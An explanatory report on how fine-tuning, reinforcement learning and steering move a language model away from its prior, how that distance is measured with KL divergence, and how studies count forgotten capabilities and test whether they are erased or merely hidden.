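# How far a trained language model can be pushed from its prior before its capabilities degrade

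## What it means to move a model away from its prior

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. In pretraining, developers fit the network to an enormous body of writing, and in post-training they adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions or solve particular kinds of problem. Users can then change its behaviour again by training it further, editing its internal signals or just typing a prompt. Each of these changes moves the model away from where it started and can harm abilities it already had. For example, a model tuned to write friendly customer emails may become worse at algebra.

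Every model may have a fixed tolerance for change that depends on its size and pretraining, much as a steel beam has a load beyond which it stays bent. Testing this requires defining the starting point, what counts as a push, and how to measure the distance.

### The starting point

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a probability for each token from the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

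P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Pretraining produces the base model by adjusting a network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, so that texts from the training corpus get a high probability. In practice, the training program minimises the average of −log P(x) over texts x in the corpus. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this as density estimation, the statistical problem of recovering a distribution from samples of it. The paper treats next-word prediction as only one way to do this, since any distribution over whole texts implies a distribution over continuations for every opening.

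A base model continues text, and the continuation may not be an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models produced the correct name, but they differed in which continuation was likely.

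A model's prior here is its distribution over outputs before the change under study, much as a Bayesian prior is the distribution one holds before seeing evidence. Usually this is the base model's distribution, but researchers often start from a model that already follows instructions, sometimes because they have no choice. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) notes, for example, that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B has no released base model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses "base" for an instruction-tuned model in its language experiments. A model's distance from one starting point is a poor guide to its distance from another.

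Even a true base model no longer reflects only text that people happened to write. Olmo 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published every training stage, was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data and 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents, depending on model size. The midtraining mix deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, and all three stages come before the model released as Olmo 3 Base. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists several recent coding models, including GLM-5 and Composer 2, whose developers used hundreds of billions of tokens for midtraining. A short distance between a base model and its chat version may therefore mean only that the developers had already made some of the changes during midtraining.

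### The ways of pushing

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it uses little data by comparison. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts it at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, under 1% of the pretraining figure. But token counts are a poor guide to effort. By Lambert's estimate, post-training took about 5% of the computing used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and the share at leading developers has grown since.

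Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The loss is

L_SFT = −E[log π(y|x)], with y from the example answers,

where E stands for an average. This is the pretraining loss on a much smaller and more selective set of texts. Nothing in it refers to what the model would have written unprompted by the examples. If the original model would almost never have produced a given answer, training pulls towards that answer all the same.

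In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers and something else scores them. In the form that Shenfeld and colleagues use, the loss is

L_RL = −E[A(x,y) · log π(y|x)], with y from the model itself,

where A, the advantage, is the answer's reward relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. Training data that the model under training has sampled is called on-policy. Lambert points out that the term has a strict use and a loose one. Strictly, the samples come from the model exactly as it stands at that step. In work on preference training, people also apply the word to samples from a slightly earlier version, such as the checkpoint from which the run began.

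The reward can come from a program that checks a sum or runs code. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a model of what people prefer. Annotators compare pairs of answers, developers train this reward model to predict their choices, and RL then trains the language model to score higher on it. Later work followed the approach of OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022). Lambert reports that InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for RL.

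All of these methods change the weights. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. Prompts and conversations change only the model's input, so the comparison is between its answers to a question alone and its answers to the same question after, say, forty turns of role-play. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2025) proposes that steering and prompting both shift a model's belief in hidden concepts such as a persona. In this theory, steering changes the concept's prior probability, and context adds evidence for the concept. "Prior" there means a distribution over concepts, whereas in this report's title it means a distribution over outputs.

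### Measuring the distance

The usual measure of how far a model has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let π₀ be the original model and π the changed one. For any answer, take the difference between the log probabilities that the two models give it, and then average over answers. The average can run over either model's answers:

- Reverse KL: KL(π||π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)), an average over what the changed model produces.
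- Forward KL: KL(π₀||π) = Σ π₀(y) · log(π₀(y)/π(y)), an average over what the original model produced.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Both quantities are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a base model gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The log ratio of new to old probability is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for A and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for B. Reverse KL weights these log ratios by the new probabilities, which gives 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.37 nats. Forward KL flips their signs and weights them by the old probabilities, which gives −0.5 × 0.588 + 0.5 × 1.609, or about 0.51 nats. The gap between the two measures widens as training shifts more probability to A.

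| New probabilities of A and B | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.69 | infinite |

Forward KL rises sharply when training removes outputs the base model used to produce, while reverse KL rises sharply when training makes rare outputs common. If the base model gave answers A and B equal probability and training eliminated B, reverse KL would be 0.69 nats and forward KL would be infinite. If the base model had instead given A and B probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and training had evened them out, reverse KL would be 2.76 nats and forward KL only 0.69.

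The names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" often cause confusion. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) assigns them according to which distribution stays fixed while the other is optimised. Here the original model is the fixed distribution, as in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). Lambert also writes, correctly, that SFT minimises forward KL and RL minimises reverse KL, but in that usage the fixed distribution is the training target. For SFT, the target is the set of example answers, and the forward KL to it equals the SFT loss minus a constant. An SFT run can therefore move closer to its target while both divergences from the original model increase.

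A KL figure means little without the length of the text and the set of prompts it was measured on. The divergence over a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so 0.01 nats per token comes to 2 nats over a 200-token answer. The prompts matter because a model can move a long way on chemistry questions and hardly at all on poetry. KL is also not a distance in the mathematical sense. It usually differs between the two directions, and the KL from a base model to a later version can exceed the sum of the KL from the base model to a chat model and the KL from the chat model to that later version.

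### Why trainers hold a model near its prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from what happens with no restraint. If the only goal is the highest expected reward, the best possible model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This holds even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty and maximise

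E[r(y)] − β · KL(π||π₀),

where r is the reward and β sets how much a nat of movement costs. The best model for this objective has a simple form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule with the original model as the prior and the reward in the place of evidence, which is the strict reason for the word "prior".

In the two-answer example, suppose A has a reward of 2.2, B has a reward of 0, and β is 1. The formula multiplies A's odds by e^2.2, about 9, so even odds become nine to one and the best model gives A a probability of 0.9. This model scores 1.6 on the penalised objective, compared with 1.1 for staying at 0.5 and 1.5 for always choosing A. An answer that starts with a probability of one in a million needs a reward advantage of nearly 14β to reach even odds with the rest, and an answer that starts at zero stays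 there. Real training runs only approximate this optimum, and some use no penalty at all.

### The tolerance idea as four claims

Lambert reports that much research on RLHF concerns how to spend a "KL budget". The phrase suggests a sum that the model can afford. Taken seriously, that is several claims at once:

1. One distance predicts capability loss whatever the method. Two models at the same distance from the same prior have lost the same amount, whether SFT, RL or steering took them there.
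2. The loss is negligible below some distance and grows fast above it.
3. That distance belongs to the model, and not to the data or the method that moved it.
4. It changes in a regular way with model size and pretraining, so that a developer could estimate it in advance.

These claims can fail separately. Claim 1 could be true even if the loss climbs smoothly from the first nat. KL would then indicate how much loss each step causes, but there would be no range without loss. Claim 2 could hold for every method, but claim 3 would be false if the threshold differed between methods. Even then, a weak version of claim 4 might hold if larger models lose less under every recipe.

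Shenfeld and colleagues are the clearest advocates of claim 1. They propose that the forward KL, measured only on the new task's prompts, predicts how much a model forgets of everything else. The closest published idea to the other claims is the "basin" in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025). A model has a σ-basin on a benchmark if adding random noise of scale σ to every weight lowers its average score by no more than a chosen amount τ. Chen and colleagues hold that capabilities are stable inside the basin and collapse outside it, and that basins grow with model size. As this definition shows, a tolerance has a value only once an acceptable drop in score, here τ, is specified. But σ measures movement in the weights, and there is no general way to convert that into nats. Chen and colleagues also distinguish random directions from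 the worst direction, along which they expect a small step to do great damage. This complicates claim 3, because the training data determines the direction.

Tolerance is how far a model can move from its prior before capability loss passes a stated level. Elasticity is how readily a model that has moved returns towards its earlier behaviour under further training. Plasticity is how well it can still learn something new.

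## How lost capability is measured

Researchers usually measure lost capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They test the model before and after the change and take the difference in accuracy. This difference can be close to zero even when the model has lost a good deal of capability, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

### Losses that an average hides

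Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions and then tested it on four unrelated benchmarks. On average, 3.56% of the test questions went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right. Because these changes nearly cancelled out, accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points and did not reveal them.

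A model's benchmark score can rise even though the model now gets some questions wrong that it used to get right. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026), one fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B Instruct gained 114 correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and lost 84 that the original had got right, for a net gain of 30.

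When a model gains one correct answer and loses another, how much the swap matters depends on the questions. Two long-division problems test the same skill, so solving one and missing the other changes little. Questions about facts are different because each tests separate knowledge. As Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

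Averages are still common. *InstructReplay* (2026), a paper on teaching models new facts, defines forgetting as the average decline over five benchmarks and counts any gain as zero. This prevents a gain in coding from hiding a decline in mathematics, but gains and losses on different questions within one benchmark still cancel out. Accuracy can therefore stay flat while gains and losses both grow, so a flat stretch in an accuracy curve is weak evidence for claim 2, which holds that there is a range of movement with negligible loss.

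### Counting individual answers

Harmon and colleagues compare the two models question by question. Over a set of N questions, they define

F = (questions right before and wrong after) / N

BT = (questions wrong before and right after) / N

The change in accuracy is backward transfer (BT) minus forgetting (F). Backward transfer is a term from continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another.

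*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined F as the "negative flip rate", to check whether an upgraded model makes errors that the old one avoided. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) added F and BT for compressed models and found that the sum correlates well with KL divergence from the original model. F + BT therefore behaves like a distance, while BT − F is a net change in capability. A model could move far from the original in KL divergence, flip many answers and still get the same score, so a test of claim 1 needs to measure F separately.

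The apparent size of a loss also depends on the denominator. Cho and colleagues report "Retention", the share of originally correct answers that are still correct. In one of their runs with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy on unrelated tasks fell by only 2 percentage points, but Retention was 89.6%. The model therefore got about a tenth of the questions it had originally answered correctly wrong after training.

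### Correcting for guesses

In a multiple-choice test, a model may guess right before training and guess wrong afterwards without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. Each lucky hit then comes with k − 1 misses on average, so at accuracy a the share of lucky hits is (1 − a)/(k − 1). They multiply the lucky hits before training by the error rate after training:

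F_chance = (1 − a_pre)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_post)

The adjusted forgetting is F minus this product, with negative results set to zero. The chance share of BT is the same product, so the correction normally does not alter the net change.

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no question goes from wrong to right, so raw forgetting is 10%. If 20% of answers were wrong before training, about 20/3, or 6.7%, were right by luck. Multiplying this by the 30% error rate after training gives 2%, so chance accounts for 2 of the 10 percentage points and adjusted forgetting is 8%. Harmon and colleagues use the same example but give the result as "about 6%", which does not follow from their formula. The discrepancy appears in both the first version (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) and the one published at ICLR 2026.

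The correction is probably too small. It uses the error rate over all questions, but lucky guesses occur only on questions the model does not know, where a new guess among four options is wrong three times out of four. A model with 80% accuracy would get about 6.7% of all questions right by luck. If its knowledge stays the same but it guesses again, it loses three quarters of those, or 5% of all questions, and gains another 5%, so its accuracy stays at 80%. The formula removes only 1.3 points of that loss, leaving 3.7% of apparent forgetting. Real models do not guess uniformly, and one that always favours the same wrong option would change its answers less often. Still, an error of this size would matter for a result of 8 or 9%.

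As a check, Harmon and colleagues also counted only the cases in which two runs with different random seeds agreed, both before and after training. This stricter measure correlated highly with the adjusted one across benchmarks, so comparisons between benchmarks or models are more reliable than the absolute levels.

Even without multiple-choice options, a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, because its output is sampled. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), two runs of the same 14 models differed on 221 of 4,116 results, or 5.4%. The rate ranged from zero for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 10.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Random flips can only add to F, so they bias it upward. Averaging over several seeds makes the measurement less variable but does not remove this bias. A useful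 baseline is to run the original model twice, with no training in between, and count how many answers change from correct to incorrect.

### Forgetting by training stage

Harmon and colleagues applied their method to nearly 30 pairs of models, each a released model and the checkpoint its developers trained it from. They used about 100 sub-benchmarks, grouped by subject, and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. Base models got a few worked examples to teach them the answer format, while instruction-tuned models got instructions and reasoned step by step. The researchers call forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%.

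The table gives results for some of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, as percentages of questions, with the correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests.

| Changed model | Starting point | Forgetting, all groups | Backward transfer, all groups | Forgetting, culture | Backward transfer, free-form maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder (more pretraining, on code) | Qwen2.5 Base | 7.6 | 6.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
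| Qwen2.5 Instruct (instruction tuning) | Qwen2.5 Base | 8.2 | 11.0 | 16.5 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (instruction tuning) | Llama 3.1 Base | 10.8 | 11.4 | 25.3 | 11.8 |
| R1 Distill Llama (reasoning) | Llama 3.1 Base | 9.3 | 15.4 | 29.0 | 49.2 |
| s1.1 (reasoning, little data) | Qwen2.5 Instruct | 7.7 | 9.1 | 12.1 | 14.3 |
| OpenThinker3 (reasoning, much data) | Qwen2.5 Instruct | 8.4 | 9.7 | 16.4 | 38.7 |
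| Nemotron Code Reasoning (code, much data) | Qwen2.5 Instruct | 17.7 | 6.7 | 21.8 | 15.8 |
| OpenMath2 (mathematics, much data) | Llama 3.1 Base | 28.8 | 4.2 | 49.9 | 14.6 |

Harmon and colleagues found that continued pretraining on a single domain caused low to moderate forgetting and brought few gains elsewhere. Instruction tuning caused similar forgetting but improved mathematics substantially. Reasoning training from a base model brought larger gains in mathematics and logic, with about the same forgetting. When developers started from an instruction-tuned model and used little data, there was little forgetting or improvement outside free-form mathematics. With a lot of data, the results varied and no single factor explained them, though models trained on a broad mix generally forgot less than those trained only on code or mathematics. The study found no systematic difference between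 SFT and RL.

The losses after instruction tuning and reasoning training were largest in the groups labelled culture and knowledge, but these labels are broader than what the tests measure. The culture group has only two tasks, judging whether statements about sport are plausible and recommending films. The knowledge group includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. Lower scores in these groups are evidence of forgetting, but they do not establish that post-training reduces cultural knowledge in general.

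The gains also need careful interpretation. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that supplies many of the mathematics questions, base models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, while their successors could reason first. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the backward transfer from base models to better instruction following. The base models' low scores also limit how much their successors could forget. Llama 3.1 8B Base, for example, solved only 3.7% of the free-form mathematics problems.

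Three models in the table, including OpenMath2, started from the same Llama 3.1 8B Base. (Harmon and colleagues list OpenMath2 as trained from an instruction-tuned model, but the starting scores implied by their tables match the base model's in every group.) OpenMath2 forgot about three times as much as the other two. Claim 3, that the tolerance is a property of the model, could still be true if OpenMath2 moved further from the base. The study did not measure KL, so its results can't show whether it did.

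### Why earlier experiments found more forgetting

Harmon and colleagues compare their results with ten earlier studies and rate the forgetting in seven of them as high. For instance, continual fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores by about 10% in experiments by Luo and colleagues (2025). Part of the contrast comes from how forgetting is labelled. If that figure means ten percentage points, raw forgetting must have been at least 10%, which could still count as moderate on the newer scale. Training data probably explains some of the rest. Continual-learning experiments often train a model on a series of separate tasks, whereas developers of general-purpose models tend to mix many kinds of data. The heavy losses of the models trained only on code or mathematics fit this explanation.

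Another part of the difference may come from how the scoring software extracts answers. When Harmon and colleagues gave the Qwen2.5 Coder models a chat-style prompt without examples, forgetting appeared large, but much of it disappeared when the prompt included a few examples. Some code-trained models put the right answer inside a Python program, where the scoring software could not find it, and others gave a number when the test required a letter. As a check, Harmon and colleagues had a second language model extract the answers, which made the worst outlier less extreme but left the overall trends the same.

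*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. A software bug put a stray marker in front of one model's otherwise correct answers, and the grader failed them for it. Once the researchers fixed the bug, an apparent loss became a gain. They concluded that almost nothing the models seemed to have forgotten was gone. A failing grade alone doesn't show whether an ability was erased, whether it is merely hidden, or whether the answer was in the wrong format.

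### What a model can do and what it does

A user may care about the format in its own right. A model that knows the answer but cannot produce the valid table a program expects is of little use to that program. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, therefore count any harmful drift in behaviour as forgetting, and they sort it into three groups:

- CAN covers what the model is able to do under good prompting, such as recalling facts, reasoning, and working in several languages.
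- WILL covers what it does by default, including how readily it answers and how much it writes.
- HOW covers whether it keeps to instructions and formats, uses tools correctly and stays consistent over several turns.

The suite draws on 28 existing benchmarks, some of them modified. The format test, for example, has the model answer mathematics problems in a prescribed data structure and checks whether a program can read the answers. Of the suite's 52 metrics, 14 use another language model as a judge. Thede and colleagues trained seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on legal or medical data mixed with general data. Each prior is therefore an already post-trained model, and they report each result as a percentage change from that model's score.

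After supervised fine-tuning on the legal mix, the changes included the following:

| Capability | Group | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and basic skills | CAN | −4.3% | −11.3% | little change |
| Coverage of the expected points | WILL | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | WILL | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | WILL | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
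| Following explicit instructions | HOW | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

Default behaviour and multilingual performance shifted most, with multilingual performance falling by up to 29.4% in the Llama models. The usual benchmarks can show no sign of these changes. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on a standard instruction-following test, while its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

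These percentages are relative to each model's starting score, while those of Harmon and colleagues are shares of questions, so the two are not comparable. A five-point fall is a 5.6% loss for a model that started at 90 and a 12.5% loss for one that started at 40, so a relative scale makes strong models look more stable. CapTrack also uses average scores, so gains on some questions still cancel losses on others within each benchmark.

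A lower score doesn't always mean a loss. A law firm, for example, may want shorter answers. In one CapTrack test, the researchers cut the question off the end of a long prompt and recorded how often the model still tried to respond. The rate fell by 54.9% for Gemma after supervised fine-tuning, which many users would consider an improvement if the model would otherwise have invented an answer. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that whether such a shift is harmful depends on how the model is used.

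Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 12.7% and direct preference optimisation (DPO) by about 2.5%, with the same amount of data, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, using a frozen copy of the original model as a reference. The result is compatible with claim 1 if DPO keeps the model closer to its prior, but Thede and colleagues did not measure the divergence.

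Their results are harder to reconcile with the idea that each model has a single tolerance for change. Under the same fine-tuning recipe, Gemma lost more knowledge and more of its default style than Qwen, yet its multilingual performance barely changed while Qwen's fell. Which model tolerates more change depends on the capability, so claims 2 to 4 are well defined only once someone specifies which capability must be preserved.

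## Whether the capability is erased or only hidden

A model that starts to fail a test after further training may still have the tested ability in its weights. The ability is hidden if it returns with a different prompt, a little training on unrelated material, or a prefilled opening, in which someone else writes the first words of the model's answer. It is erased if relearning it takes about as much data as teaching it to a model that never had it.

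Whether a capability is erased or only hidden affects how far a model can move before losing it. Suppose fine-tuning cuts a model's accuracy in mathematics from 90% to 60%, and training on fifty everyday chat answers then brings it back to 89%. Fifty chats cannot teach that much mathematics, so the weights must have held the ability throughout. A developer who skips the repair still has a worse model, but the weights can move past the point where the score fell before they lose the ability itself. Claim 2, that loss is negligible below some distance, could then hold for two different distances on the same model and benchmark, a shorter one for the score and a longer one for the ability. A repair also has to preserve the intended change, because undoing the fine-tuning puts the model back near its prior.

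The idea that fine-tuning mostly hides abilities is several years old. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, argued that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them. A few training steps on a relevant task were enough to restore a wrapped capability. Earlier in 2023, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that the model implicitly infers which task it faces and that fine-tuning shifts this inference, so a different prompt can restore an ability that seemed lost. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, proposed that many drops in performance reflect a loss of "task alignment" rather than knowledge, and found that the first training steps on a new task can cause this loss. If these accounts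 are right, restoring a hidden ability should take little or no further training.

### Training on another model's answers

In 2026, researchers tested this by fine-tuning "student" models on "teacher" models' answers to Alpaca, a set of everyday chat requests. The students were already post-trained, so their prior was that of a chat model. Most runs used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The researchers then gave each student 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: MMLU, IFEval (which tests instruction following), and two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and Olympiads.

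The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval, but some did much worse on MATH-500 and Olympiads, and the loss varied widely between student-teacher pairs. Removing the few simple mathematics problems in Alpaca made no difference. An MMLU answer is a single token, whereas competition problems usually need a long chain of reasoning, and scores fell more on the harder levels of MATH-500. The students had become worse at long reasoning, and the researchers considered four explanations.

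One explanation was that the student infers from the chat answers how capable the teacher is, then imitates a weak one. But Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models. A line fitted across all the pairs predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally good. Weak teachers may still add to the damage, since the Llama models, which are poor at mathematics, accounted for most of the fit.

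Another possible explanation was that training on high-perplexity text, meaning text to which the student assigns low probability, changes its weights erratically. Across the pairs, however, perplexity correlated only weakly with the loss. Lists of three-digit numbers generated by the teacher also had higher perplexity than the chat answers, yet training students on them did much less harm. Perplexity under the prior is therefore a poor guide to the damage. This does not refute claim 1, which concerns how far the model itself has moved.

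If training had simply added noise to the weights, the student should have become worse in every context. To check this, the researchers trained a student on an equal mix of its own answers, labelled mode A in the system prompt, and the teacher's answers, labelled mode B. Afterwards it did worse at mathematics in mode B but not in mode A. The weights therefore still held the full ability, and the label determined whether the model used it. But the mode A examples may have helped to protect the ability, so the experiment does not prove that the ability survives training on the teacher's answers alone.

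The researchers favour the fourth explanation, that the student adopts a style of reasoning it is bad at using. Qwen models, for instance, lay out their mathematics with LaTeX and markdown formatting. After training on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely formats its chat answers that way, they stopped. Several results support this account:

- A small number of generic chat answers that the student had written before its training on the teacher usually restored its performance quickly. The researchers consider this their strongest evidence.
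- Prefilling the damaged Qwen model's answers with text from the original Qwen raised its score much faster than the same kind of opening raised the score of Llama models. The comparison matters because an opening can give away part of the solution, which would help Llama too.
- Two Qwen3 models that can reason before answering lost less when the training examples contained only final answers and the researchers switched reasoning on for the test.
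- Training students on answers they had written themselves in the voice of a pirate did little or no harm, except on IFEval. An odd voice alone is evidently not enough.

LoRA leaves the original weights in place, which makes recovery unsurprising, so the researchers repeated the experiment with full-weight training on the students below 100 billion parameters. The Qwen students recovered completely when trained on their own earlier answers. Llama-70B fit the pattern less well, since it recovered only in part and its losses appeared in both modes. The researchers suggest that it may not reliably distinguish its own writing from that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but they could not explain why this would matter only in full-weight training.

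They also gave a damaged Qwen-30B up to 64 attempts at each Olympiad problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This narrowed the gap to the original model but did not close it. Reinforcement learning restored performance in some students but not in others. The incomplete recoveries could reflect real loss or repairs that were too weak.

Other researchers have found similar effects. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) had either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite the same training answers. The student kept more of its score on GPQA, a hard science exam, when it trained on its own rewrites than when it trained on GPT-4.1's. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered the score, while rewrites by the larger Qwen3.6-27B preserved it about as well as the student's own. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning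 Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues also identify the style gap between the training data and the model as the key to forgetting. They had a teacher and a student take turns writing each example. Training on the result raised a coding score by 11.25%, while training on the teacher's text alone lowered it by 3.25%.

These results count against claim 3, that the tolerance is a property of the model and not of the data, because the same student lost different amounts of capability depending on who had phrased its training answers. A defender of the claim could reply that the student moved less from its prior when it trained on its own rewrites. It did learn the target behaviour less strongly in that case, which is consistent with the reply.

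De la Fuente and Conmy also tested whether they could restore lost capability while keeping the intended change. They trained Qwen3-32B on Claude's answers, which followed a philosophy of impermanence meant to make the model less inclined to self-interested misbehaviour. This lowered its GPQA score. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to generic instructions from the start of training recovered most of the score and kept the new behaviour. Using Claude Sonnet's answers to the same instructions did not recover the score. When they added Qwen's answers only after the training, GPQA recovered but the new behaviour faded.

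### When a prompt is not enough

A few training steps can restore an ability when a prompt fails to. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on correct solutions the model had written. The first copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each, and the second saw 4,480 solutions once. Both then solved about 95% of a set of competition problems. After twenty further updates on everyday instructions, at three times the earlier learning rate, the first copy fell to 59.3% while the second stayed at 94.7%. Twenty updates on puzzles with bare answers lowered the first copy's score to 22.5%.

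Sheikh had prefilled the opening of the model's reasoning in all these tests, so the loss was more than a failure to start reasoning. Adding "Wait" whenever the model stopped too early recovered 41% of the extra loss after the instruction training but only 6.5% after the bare-answer training. By a criterion Sheikh had preregistered, this meant the competence was lost.

Results from further training contradicted that conclusion. After the instruction training, a single update on new worked solutions raised accuracy from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates, or 160 examples, closed 98% of the gap to the other copy. The worked solutions might have retaught the mathematics, so Sheikh also tried chat answers that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates on these closed 98% of the gap after the instruction training and 97% after the bare-answer training. All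 of these experiments used LoRA, and recovery might require more training with full-weight training.

A model that skips its reasoning can also appear to have lost a skill. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on chemistry answers that had no separate reasoning section. The model then produced a complete reasoning section on only 60% of school mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 80% overall and 98% on the problems with complete reasoning, which implies about 53% on the rest. However, the model may have skipped its reasoning mainly on hard problems, in which case 98% overstates how accurate it would be if it always reasoned.

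### Fast suppression and slow drift

A repair may work early in fine-tuning but fail later. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed both kinds of loss over very long runs, using an artificial grammar whose structure they knew completely. Each sequence starts as one root symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. The main experiment used 24 possible symbols, each with six interchangeable rules at every level.

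Luo and colleagues pretrained a network of 12.6 million parameters on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training, for up to ten million steps, on sequences that used only the other three. This let them measure two things separately:

- Behaviour: how often the model used deleted rules in sequences it wrote itself.
- Representation: whether it still treated a deleted rule in its input as equivalent to the rules that remained, judging by its internal activations.

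The share of deleted rules in the model's own output fell quickly from one half to nearly zero. The model's representations barely changed, and it could still predict what followed a context full of deleted rules. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

Suppression reached the lowest level of the grammar first. The time to suppress level ℓ grew roughly as k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept per symbol. With k = 3, the top level therefore took about five times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues relate this growth to how strongly each level's symbols correlate with single tokens, but their derivation is justified only for the lowest level.

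The two processes also responded differently to the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update. With Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, one update moves a weight by roughly η. If the updates keep pushing in the same direction, t steps move it by ηt. If they push in random directions they mostly cancel, and it moves by about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance d is then

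t = d/η for a steady push, and t = (d/η)² for random drift.

Cutting the learning rate to a third should make a steady push take three times as long and random drift nine times as long. Across three learning rates, suppression followed the first pattern and the loss of representations followed the second. The new data thus pushed the model to stop using the deleted rules, while accumulated noise in the updates slowly degraded its representations of them. The representations decayed on the same schedule even when the loss was changed to no longer push down tokens that were already very unlikely.

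Each sequence involves 15 choices of rule, and halving the number of rules doubles the probability of each remaining rule. A perfectly adapted model is therefore 15 × ln 2, or 10.4 nats, from the original grammar in reverse KL. This distance stays the same during the long stretch of training in which the representations go from intact to lost, so reverse KL over the model's own output cannot predict their loss. This is evidence against claim 1 for that measure.

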